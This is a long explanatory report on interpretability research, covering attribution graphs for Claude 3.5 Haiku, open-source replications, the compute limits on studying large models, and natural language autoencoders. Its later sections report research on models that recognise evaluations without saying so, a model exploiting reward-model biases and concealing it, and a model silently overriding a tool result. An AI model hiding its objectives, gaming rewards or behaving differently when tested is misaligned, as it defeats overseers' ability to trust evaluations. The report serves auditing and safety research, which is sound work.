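In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which they used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model and had been released five months earlier. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

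The graph contained two routes from Dallas to "Austin". On the longer one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. Latents for the word "capital" activated others that promote the name of a capital, and these combined with the Texas latents to promote "Austin". The shorter route linked Dallas directly to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the latents in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on the latents that make the model more likely to name a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing these capital latents led it to give answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

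The changes in the model's answers are stronger evidence than the changes in other latents. The researchers hold part of the network at its altered values during these experiments, which guarantees that some of the effects on latents will match the graph. They also set latents to negative multiples of their normal values, a larger change than switching them off. Even so, a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain why the model answers "Sacramento".

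### How much of Haiku the method explained

The CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers, with about 235 active on each token. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper's case studies come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

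Some of the successes revealed things that would be difficult to learn from the model's answers alone. When Haiku continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, it ended the line with "habit" instead. They found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

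Several of the failures follow from design choices. Because attention is fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits why the model attended to that word, which is that "Aunt" came before it. Induction heads do this work, and Wang and colleagues identified them in GPT-2 small by older methods. Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same gap. They show that the model answered "B" because of a latent on that option, but not how it recognised the option as correct.

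Error nodes are another obstacle because nobody can interpret them. One prompt used scrambled spelling to disguise a request to write malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive latents, but a model may answer a question because something has suppressed a latent that represents being unable to answer.

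Splitting affects transcoders as it does SAEs. The researchers tried twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. Researchers can get around this by grouping latents by hand, but that takes time and depends on their judgement.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the replacement predicts the effects of changing a latent. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the predictions became much worse over further layers. The broad steps in a graph are therefore more reliable than its details. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is safe.

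### The open-source library and the replications

Outsiders could not repeat any of these experiments on Haiku, but they soon had the tools to try them on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a public library built by participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. On 13 June 2025, less than three months after the Haiku paper, Neuronpedia announced a version that runs on its website.

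The library first supported two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and only per-layer transcoders. The Gemma transcoders came from Google's original Gemma Scope. Version 0.2, in August 2025, added support for CLTs, and its developers released CLTs for the same two models. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) repeated the Dallas experiment on Neuronpedia. Suppressing the Texas latents produced "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California latent produced "Sacramento". A researcher can do this in a web browser, without a graphics processor.

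That month, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research (the group behind Neuronpedia) reviewed their replications and reported that these confirmed many of the original findings (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*). Gemma 2 2B also activated Texas latents before those for "Austin", and it had a shortcut as well. Llama 3.2 1B used latents for the ends of clauses to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and changing these latents changed how the model continued the sentence.

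The evidence from EleutherAI and Goodfire, which each wrote their own code, is more independent than the review, which the method's inventors helped to write. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, a mechanism that earlier researchers had already described. The CLT had useful latents, including one that was active only for years ending close to 11 and promoted larger numbers. It also had one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help solve the task. The resulting account of the mechanism was more fragmented than the earlier researchers' account, probably because training for sparsity favors latents that apply to only a few inputs.

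The joint review describes a similar problem with addition. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a trigonometric method, but the graphs instead show separate latents for particular combinations of digits. Each graph traces a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without revealing the general procedure. The review also notes that in many cases error nodes still prevented researchers from tracing the important circuits, and that the behaviours found in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

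The groups also compared kinds of transcoder. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders captured more of the computation than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of weights, though not dramatically more. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 without improving the graphs, but gave a modest advantage on Llama 3.2 1B. McDougall and colleagues later found that skip connections improved graphs for Gemma 3 1B, but the comparison they present uses a single prompt.

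### Why larger models are harder

A researcher who wants SAEs for a deep model can train them one layer at a time. A CLT has to be trained on all layers together, and it has many more weights. If a model has $L$ layers, activations of length $n$ and $N$ latents per layer, then

$$\text{per-layer transcoders: } 2nNL, \qquad \text{CLT: } nNL + nN\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

The second term for the CLT counts its decoders. A latent in the first layer has a separate direction for each of the $L$ layers it writes to, a latent in the second has $L - 1$, and so on. The number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. The table applies the formulas to three models, with 16,384 latents per layer.

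| Model | Layers | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11 billion weights | 177 billion weights |

Memory is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on one H100, a widely used data-centre processor, would take about 210 hours with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B. A well-funded university group could afford that. But by the formula above, the larger CLT would have about 400 billion weights, or 800 gigabytes at two bytes each. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, and training also requires space for the optimiser's running averages, which take up more memory than the weights.

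Storing activations is another burden. The joint review estimates that the activations from all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, for a billion tokens, take up over 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid this by generating activations as they need them, but this mixes text from different documents less thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without any mixing gave significantly worse results, while the groups in the joint review found little effect on final quality. If the second finding holds more generally, smaller groups face one less barrier.

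Even Google limited its multi-layer networks to small models or a few layers. Gemma Scope 2 has single-layer dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3, but cross-layer transcoders, with up to 512K latents, only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. It also has crosscoders for every size, each covering four layers, at 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the model's depth. McDougall and colleagues used code that skips inactive latents, so computation grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The code did not reduce the number of weights, which they had to spread over many chips. They also started each multi-layer network from the trained single-layer ones to save time.

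Academic groups have begun to build tools for the same problem. EleutherAI published training code designed for groups with few graphics processors. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) at larger scale, and public research bodies in Germany and Canada partly funded it.

### The largest open models with public transcoders

In May 2026, the documentation of *circuit-tracer* listed per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and for every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion. Outsiders can therefore make attribution graphs for a 27-billion-parameter model, though with longer chains than a cross-layer transcoder would give. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries for larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but these are SAEs, which cannot replace the MLPs. It has also added graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that trace attention, the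 main thing Anthropic's original method left out.

The largest model with a CLT on the library's list is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. Anthropic has not published Haiku's parameter count, so outsiders can't tell which model is larger, but the dictionaries are easier to compare. The library labels the CLT for gpt-oss-20b "131k". If this is the total number of latents, as it is in the labels for Gemma 2 2B, Haiku's CLT has more than 200 times as many. If it is the number per layer, the total across the model's 24 layers is about 3.1 million, a tenth of the number Anthropic used in March 2025.

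## How large are the models that outsiders study, and what holds them back?

Outsiders can make attribution graphs for models with up to 27 billion parameters, but many interpretability papers study far smaller ones. The best available count comes from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which began with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research. It excluded surveys and tutorials, work from before 2019, and papers that experimented only on closed models, custom-built models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, it identified the largest open-weight model used and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law, history and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

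In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40%. Few papers covered a model that scored 70% or more. This is partly because capable open-weight models did not exist for much of the period, but many researchers kept using weak models after better ones became available. The gap in size also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released language model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the papers. In 2024, it had 10.3 times as many.

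The count has several weaknesses. All the papers come from one survey's reference list, which probably favours influential older work, and the data stop in 2024. Some models, mostly older ones similar to BERT, had no MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated their scores from those of similarly sized models. They also run a service that gives researchers access to large models, so they had an interest in showing that the field needs such a service. However, they published the data and code behind the count.

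Nobody seems to have repeated the count for later papers. The closest equivalent is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings that a language model extracted from 2024 and 2025 papers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most studied families of language models, but the published analysis does not break the findings down by model size.

Five studies from 2026 give a rough impression of recent practice, though they are not a random sample. The largest model had 7 billion parameters in Xu's study of attention circuits, 9 billion in Liu and Deng's work on what latents do, 12 billion in Ma and colleagues' work on reasoning, 26 billion in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), and 72 billion in *LatentLens* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text. The median is 12 billion. The models with 7 and 26 billion parameters use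 only 1 billion and 4 billion of them, respectively, for each token.

### The memory a large model needs

Developers usually publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a billion parameters need two gigabytes of memory. Processors commonly used for research, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, have up to 80 gigabytes each.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors needed |
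|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

The last column gives the minimum memory. An experiment also needs memory for activations, especially if it involves gradients, because the processors must then keep every layer's activations until the calculation is complete. Mixture-of-experts models need as much memory for their weights as dense models of the same size. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens use different parameters, so the whole model has to be in memory.

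Researchers can cut the memory a model needs to a half or a quarter by rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits. Rounding changes the network slightly, so they should check that it has not altered the mechanism they want to study.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models with up to 70 billion parameters feasible for a laboratory with 80 GB processors. Larger models are much harder to program. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a standard server with eight H100s, so a researcher has to split its matrices across processors in at least two servers. Parts of an activation may then be on different machines, and the researcher's code has to collect them before changing the activation, then distribute the result again.

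Larger models also have more components to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that patching experiments scale poorly with model size. Patching every attention head once takes 144 runs for GPT-2 small. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, so it requires 16,128 runs, or 112 times as many. Computation per run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so each run takes about 3,300 times as much computation, and the whole experiment about 370,000 times as much. Gradient-based estimates, like those Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia, avoid most of the additional runs but are less exact.

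These obstacles cannot explain why so many researchers chose models that scored below 40% on MMLU. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60% and needs only 14 GB of memory, so anyone who could run the larger Pythia models could have run it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure may hold researchers back. This is convincing for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but researchers who chose weaker small models must mostly have had other reasons. Some will have started their projects before better models were available, and others wanted a model that earlier papers had already described.

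### Sharing one copy of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built at Northeastern University, reduces the memory problem by letting many researchers share one running copy of a model. The researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free programming library.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where Llama 3.1 8B processes the location of a building. The model completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". She writes a short program that replaces the activation at the end of "Louvre", at one early layer, with the activation at the end of "Colosseum" from a similar sentence. NNsight records these steps as an "intervention graph", which lists the operations, how they depend on one another, and where they connect to the model's own computation. It then sends the graph to NDIF's servers, which run the model, make the change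 and return only the results she asked to save. In this example, the answer changes to "Rome".

One user's experiment does not disturb another's, because each graph affects only its own run and users cannot permanently change the shared parameters. In the version Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described, users took turns on the shared copy, and the developers planned to combine several users' experiments in a single run.

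At an ordinary supercomputing centre, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads the model herself, which takes longer for larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared this arrangement with NDIF on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. NDIF users had almost no wait for loading. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, but patching was still faster on NDIF than on the researchers' own server for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

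They also tested Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. Petals was about as fast for ordinary text generation but much slower for patching, because activations had to travel to the researcher's computer and back to be changed.

NDIF is free to use. According to its *Get Started* page, it hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. On its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, NDIF also shows gpt-oss-20b, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and offers to load other models on request, including training checkpoints.

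Users may have to wait for the largest models. An unofficial copy of another version of NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the 405B model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means that NDIF has to load them first. The same page lists six servers with four A40 processors each and one larger server with eight H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each, or about 1,130 GB in total. The larger server can hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, but it can't hold DeepSeek-R1 at the same time, even if DeepSeek-R1 is stored at 8 bits. A trillion-parameter model would fit only at reduced precision.

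The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF with a $9 million grant. The computing power comes from the Delta system at the University of Illinois. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says the project also uses resources from the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, supported several of the researchers. Public funding restricts who can take part. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, although anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware.

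Training a dictionary would put a much heavier load on a shared service than patching does. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Suppose a researcher wants activations from Llama 3.1 405B for 4 billion tokens, the smallest number Google used for a Gemma Scope SAE. That requires

$$2 \times (405 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ operations}.$$

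If each H200 performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, the work takes 2,250 processor-hours, or nearly 12 days on all eight H200s. Nobody else could use them during that time. NDIF therefore makes large models available mainly for experiments that need a modest number of runs.

### Three gaps compared

Capable open-weight models become available to outsiders soon after comparable closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

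The lag varies from model to model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so by this comparison Kimi was more than five months behind. But the margins of error are several points wide, so the true order could be the reverse.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated that open models were about six months behind the frontier and expected the lag to stay between six and nine months. Lambert, who works on the OLMo models, also suspects that combined scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, partly because developers can tune a model to public benchmarks.

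Researchers who rely on SAEs face a further delay, because someone has to train the SAEs after the developer finishes the model. The next table compares release dates for four families. A model counts as covered only if the set includes SAEs for every layer.

| Family | First release | Dictionary set | Delay | Largest model in the family | Largest model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | Gemma Scope, July 2024 | 1 month | 27B | 9B |
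| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Llama Scope, October 2024 | 3 months | 405B | 8B |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | 9 months | 27B | 27B |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Less than 8 months | 397B | 35B |

Google's researchers presumably had Gemma 2 before the public did, which let them publish Gemma Scope quickly. Zhengfu He and colleagues had no early access to Llama 3.1, which may be one reason Llama Scope covers only the smallest model. Gemma Scope 2 took longer but covered much more. Gemma 3 remained Google's newest open family for only about four more months, until Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026.

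The table also understates the delay, because it includes only model families that received a dictionary set. For most open-weight models, nobody has published a set that covers every layer, so the delay is open-ended. Adding the nine months for Gemma 3 to Epoch's four would be wrong, because Epoch measures the best open models, and Gemma 3 27B was not among them when its dictionaries appeared.

The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, about 29 times as many as the largest model in Qwen-Scope and 37 times as many as Gemma 3 27B. Goodfire has trained single-layer dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, which are both larger than Gemma 3 27B and the Qwen-Scope models.

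Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in some respects, however. Kimi K2.5 uses fewer parameters for each token than Llama 3.3 70B does, and its activations are shorter, with 7,168 entries instead of 8,192. It has 61 layers. A set with one 32K dictionary for the residual stream at each layer would have

$$61 \times 2 \times 7{,}168 \times 32{,}768 \approx 29 \text{ billion weights},$$

about a sixth as many as Llama Scope. Running the model on 4 billion tokens would take only about 180 processor-hours at the efficiency assumed above, although mixture-of-experts models are usually less efficient. The difficult part is getting at least 25 processors to work together, along with 57,000 GB of storage for each layer if the group saves the activations. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need wider dictionaries also suggests that 32K latents might be too few.

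### What sets the limit

The availability of weights is not the main constraint on most outside research. Researchers who study GPT-2 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose it over far more capable models that they could have downloaded. A lack of weights mainly limits researchers who want to know how a particular closed model works or who study abilities that open models do not yet have.

Computing power becomes the main constraint somewhere above 70 billion parameters. NDIF has raised this limit for patching and probing, since a student with a laptop can now run experiments on Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF counts over 110 published papers that used the service or its library, NNsight. Many of them may have used NNsight on small models, so the count does not measure how much research on very large models NDIF has made possible.

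For work with SAEs, the limit comes earlier. The largest models with dictionaries for every layer need 54 to 70 GB, so they fit on one 80 GB processor, although the larger ones leave little room for anything else. Researchers who move to a bigger model lose the ready-made dictionaries at about the point where they start to need several processors. Raising only one of these limits would help them less than it might seem, because they can run fewer experiments through a service like NDIF when a model has no dictionaries, and they can do little with dictionaries for a model they cannot run.

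Below about 30 billion parameters, researchers can mostly choose how large a model to study, and a small one is often the right choice. Van der Wal and colleagues trained each of five Pythia sizes ten times, which would be unaffordable at 70 billion parameters. GPT-2 small also remains useful for testing new methods because some of its circuits are already known. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) accepts that small models and simple tasks are valuable as controlled test cases but warns that the results may not carry over to realistic use. For example, many mechanistic studies examine the prediction of a single token, whereas users usually ask for long answers.

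Researchers cannot use a small model to study an ability it lacks. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* tested whether Llama models could identify the sentence at which a vector had been added to their activations. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance, with at most 20% correct, while the 3-billion version reached about 65% and the 8-billion version about 88%. The 8-billion version was therefore large enough for studying this ability, and it fits easily on one processor.

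Size may also matter less than other features of a model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three kinds of circuit in six models and found that attention-head design was a better predictor than parameter count of how concentrated a circuit was. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads reliably broke the behaviour. In models where every head has its own keys and values, circuits were spread over more heads and changed more with the input.

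Six models are too few to separate the effect of grouped-query attention from that of their other differences, and earlier evidence from Dotsinski and colleagues points the other way. They found less specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses grouped-query attention, than in GPT-2 small and Pythia, which do not. Still, newer models might be easier to study in some respects than older ones of the same size, which is a reason not to choose GPT-2 out of habit.

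Researchers can check their results on a larger model than the one they started with, and *LatentLens* shows why this is worthwhile. Its method describes how a language model represents parts of an image. It gave interpretable descriptions for 55 to 62% of these parts in two models with 7 billion parameters, but for only 33 to 35% in two models with 32 and 34 billion. The decline was smaller in the Molmo family, from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 78% at 72 billion, so size is unlikely to be the only cause. If the researchers had tested only the smaller models, they would have overestimated how well the method works.

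## What do the laboratories learn inside closed models, and how much do they publish?

Outsiders can check a result on a larger model only if somebody has published that model's weights. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also record and change activations inside their employers' closed models, and they have published some of their findings. Their papers explain the methods in detail and often include code, but they don't include the model, so readers have to repeat the experiments on a different one.

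### A multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind tested whether the methods that had worked on GPT-2 small would also work on a model more than 500 times its size. The larger model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and which DeepMind had described in a paper but not released. They studied how it chooses between the letters A, B, C and D on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

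Only the largest Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, could reliably name the letter of the correct answer, scoring 68%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on letters, about the same as guessing, but 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. It could identify some of the correct answers but could not match them to their letters.

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs, so patching each one separately would have taken thousands of runs. The researchers instead used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If the final normalisation factor is fixed, each component adds a certain amount to each letter's score, and a single run is enough to calculate all these amounts. Across 128 prompts, 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct letter came from 32 heads and 13 MLPs. Patching then confirmed that these 45 components together recover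 almost all of the model's performance.

Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. To find out how the heads select this letter, the researchers compressed the vectors that each head compares into three dimensions, which did not harm performance on ordinary questions. These dimensions seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item". But this explained only part of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

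Finding the important components was therefore feasible in a model of Chinchilla's size, but explaining what they compute remained difficult. The study also did not explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right, and Anthropic's later graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku have the same gap.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic published a study of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI published one on GPT-4 in June. Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million latents, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report that only 12 million of them were alive. OpenAI's had 16 million latents, about 15 million of them alive, and was trained on 40 billion tokens, five times as many as Google used for most of Gemma Scope. The largest SAEs in Google's public sets have about a million latents.

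The GPT-4 study also shows that a common measure of SAE quality can be misleading. Researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compare the loss in performance with the loss from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the GPT-4 SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate the computing power needed to train a language model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstructions. They found that this was only 10% of the power used to train GPT-4.

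A wider dictionary would help, but probably not enough. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction errors of their GPT-4 SAEs. With 32 active latents per token and $n$ latents in total, it gives roughly

$$L(n) \approx 0.20 + 1.49\, n^{-0.163},$$

where $L$ is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. An SAE with a million latents would miss about 36%, and one with 16 million about 30%. According to the formula, no SAE with 32 active latents would get below 20%, however wide it was. The researchers suggest that activations may contain noise or other structure that a sparse dictionary cannot capture.

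OpenAI released its SAE code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a public viewer for the latents of both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but it did not release the GPT-4 SAE. In 2025, it published further work on the internal features behind emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

### Turning an activation into text

A researcher who uses SAEs or attribution graphs still has to work out what each latent means. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes an activation in ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

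An NLA compresses an activation into a passage of text instead of a few active latents, using two language models. The first, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy of the same model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It produces an estimate of the original activation from the description alone.

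If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error, and the researchers report the share of variance explained:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}.$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

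The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because gradients do not pass through the separate words it outputs. For the NLAs on open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

Untrained copies produced nonsense because a language model has never received an activation from its own middle layers as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They first trained both halves of the NLA on these summaries, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

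This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the two models could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

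### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Korean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five of these conversations, each involving a different language. In all five, the NLA descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the training data.

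In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its own answer beforehand and used it in its reply. An attribution graph supported this explanation, showing that latents for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for 92.

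The researchers can also edit a description to test whether it affects behaviour. In one test, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the edit worked better than adding a random vector. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because the edited text mentioned a penalty but did not tell the model which number to choose. A similar edit, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with "mouse", worked only about half the time.

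### Does the model recognise a test?

A safety test reveals little about real use if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent this suspicion internally without writing it. To look for such cases, the researchers applied the NLA to 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a response as test-aware if a language model judged that at least one of the resulting descriptions referred to an evaluation.

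By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% in real conversations.

The comparison with real conversations matters because the counting rule magnifies small errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would flag

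$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of responses by mistake. The low rate in real use suggests that such errors are rarer than this, at least on ordinary conversations. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers manipulated the tests. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, fell when they weakened it, and stayed the same or fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

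Some of the results are hard to interpret. For SWE-bench, the judge accepted a description that only noted a match with the benchmark's format, though a model may recognise a familiar type of problem without treating the situation as a test. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA showed test awareness less often than the model's own text did, because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss the relevant sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model represents being tested.

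### An audit with a known answer

Nobody can check directly what Opus 4.6 represents, so the researchers also tried the tool on a model with a known hidden behavior. Anthropic had trained this model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents about an invented academic paper that lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases and to conceal this. One of the biases was a preference for recipes containing chocolate.

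An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to discover why the model behaved in these ways. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs helped it find individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive they shared.

This is an improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA also started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. Starting from a copy is legitimate, since auditors of a real model would do the same, but the head start may explain why the SAEs did worse. When the agent could search the pretraining data, it found the documents easily, and the NLA gave no further benefit. The layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual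 biases but not reward models.

### When the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. False claims were usually related to the text, and claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training would not obviously solve the problem.

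Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but errors in claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch, and those claims matter most in a safety audit. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could add inferences that the activation does not contain. A linear probe or an SAE has much less room to do this. The researchers recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them.

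NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one on Gemma 3 27B for a day and a half on 16 H100 processors (576 processor-hours) raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using one is slow because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of text. Describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million, so the researchers consider it impractical for anything longer.

### A cheaper lens

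In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that gives a list of words for each activation without using a second language model. It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the final layer and calculates which tokens it would predict. The logit lens gives mostly meaningless results in earlier layers, because a model represents information differently there than in the final layer.

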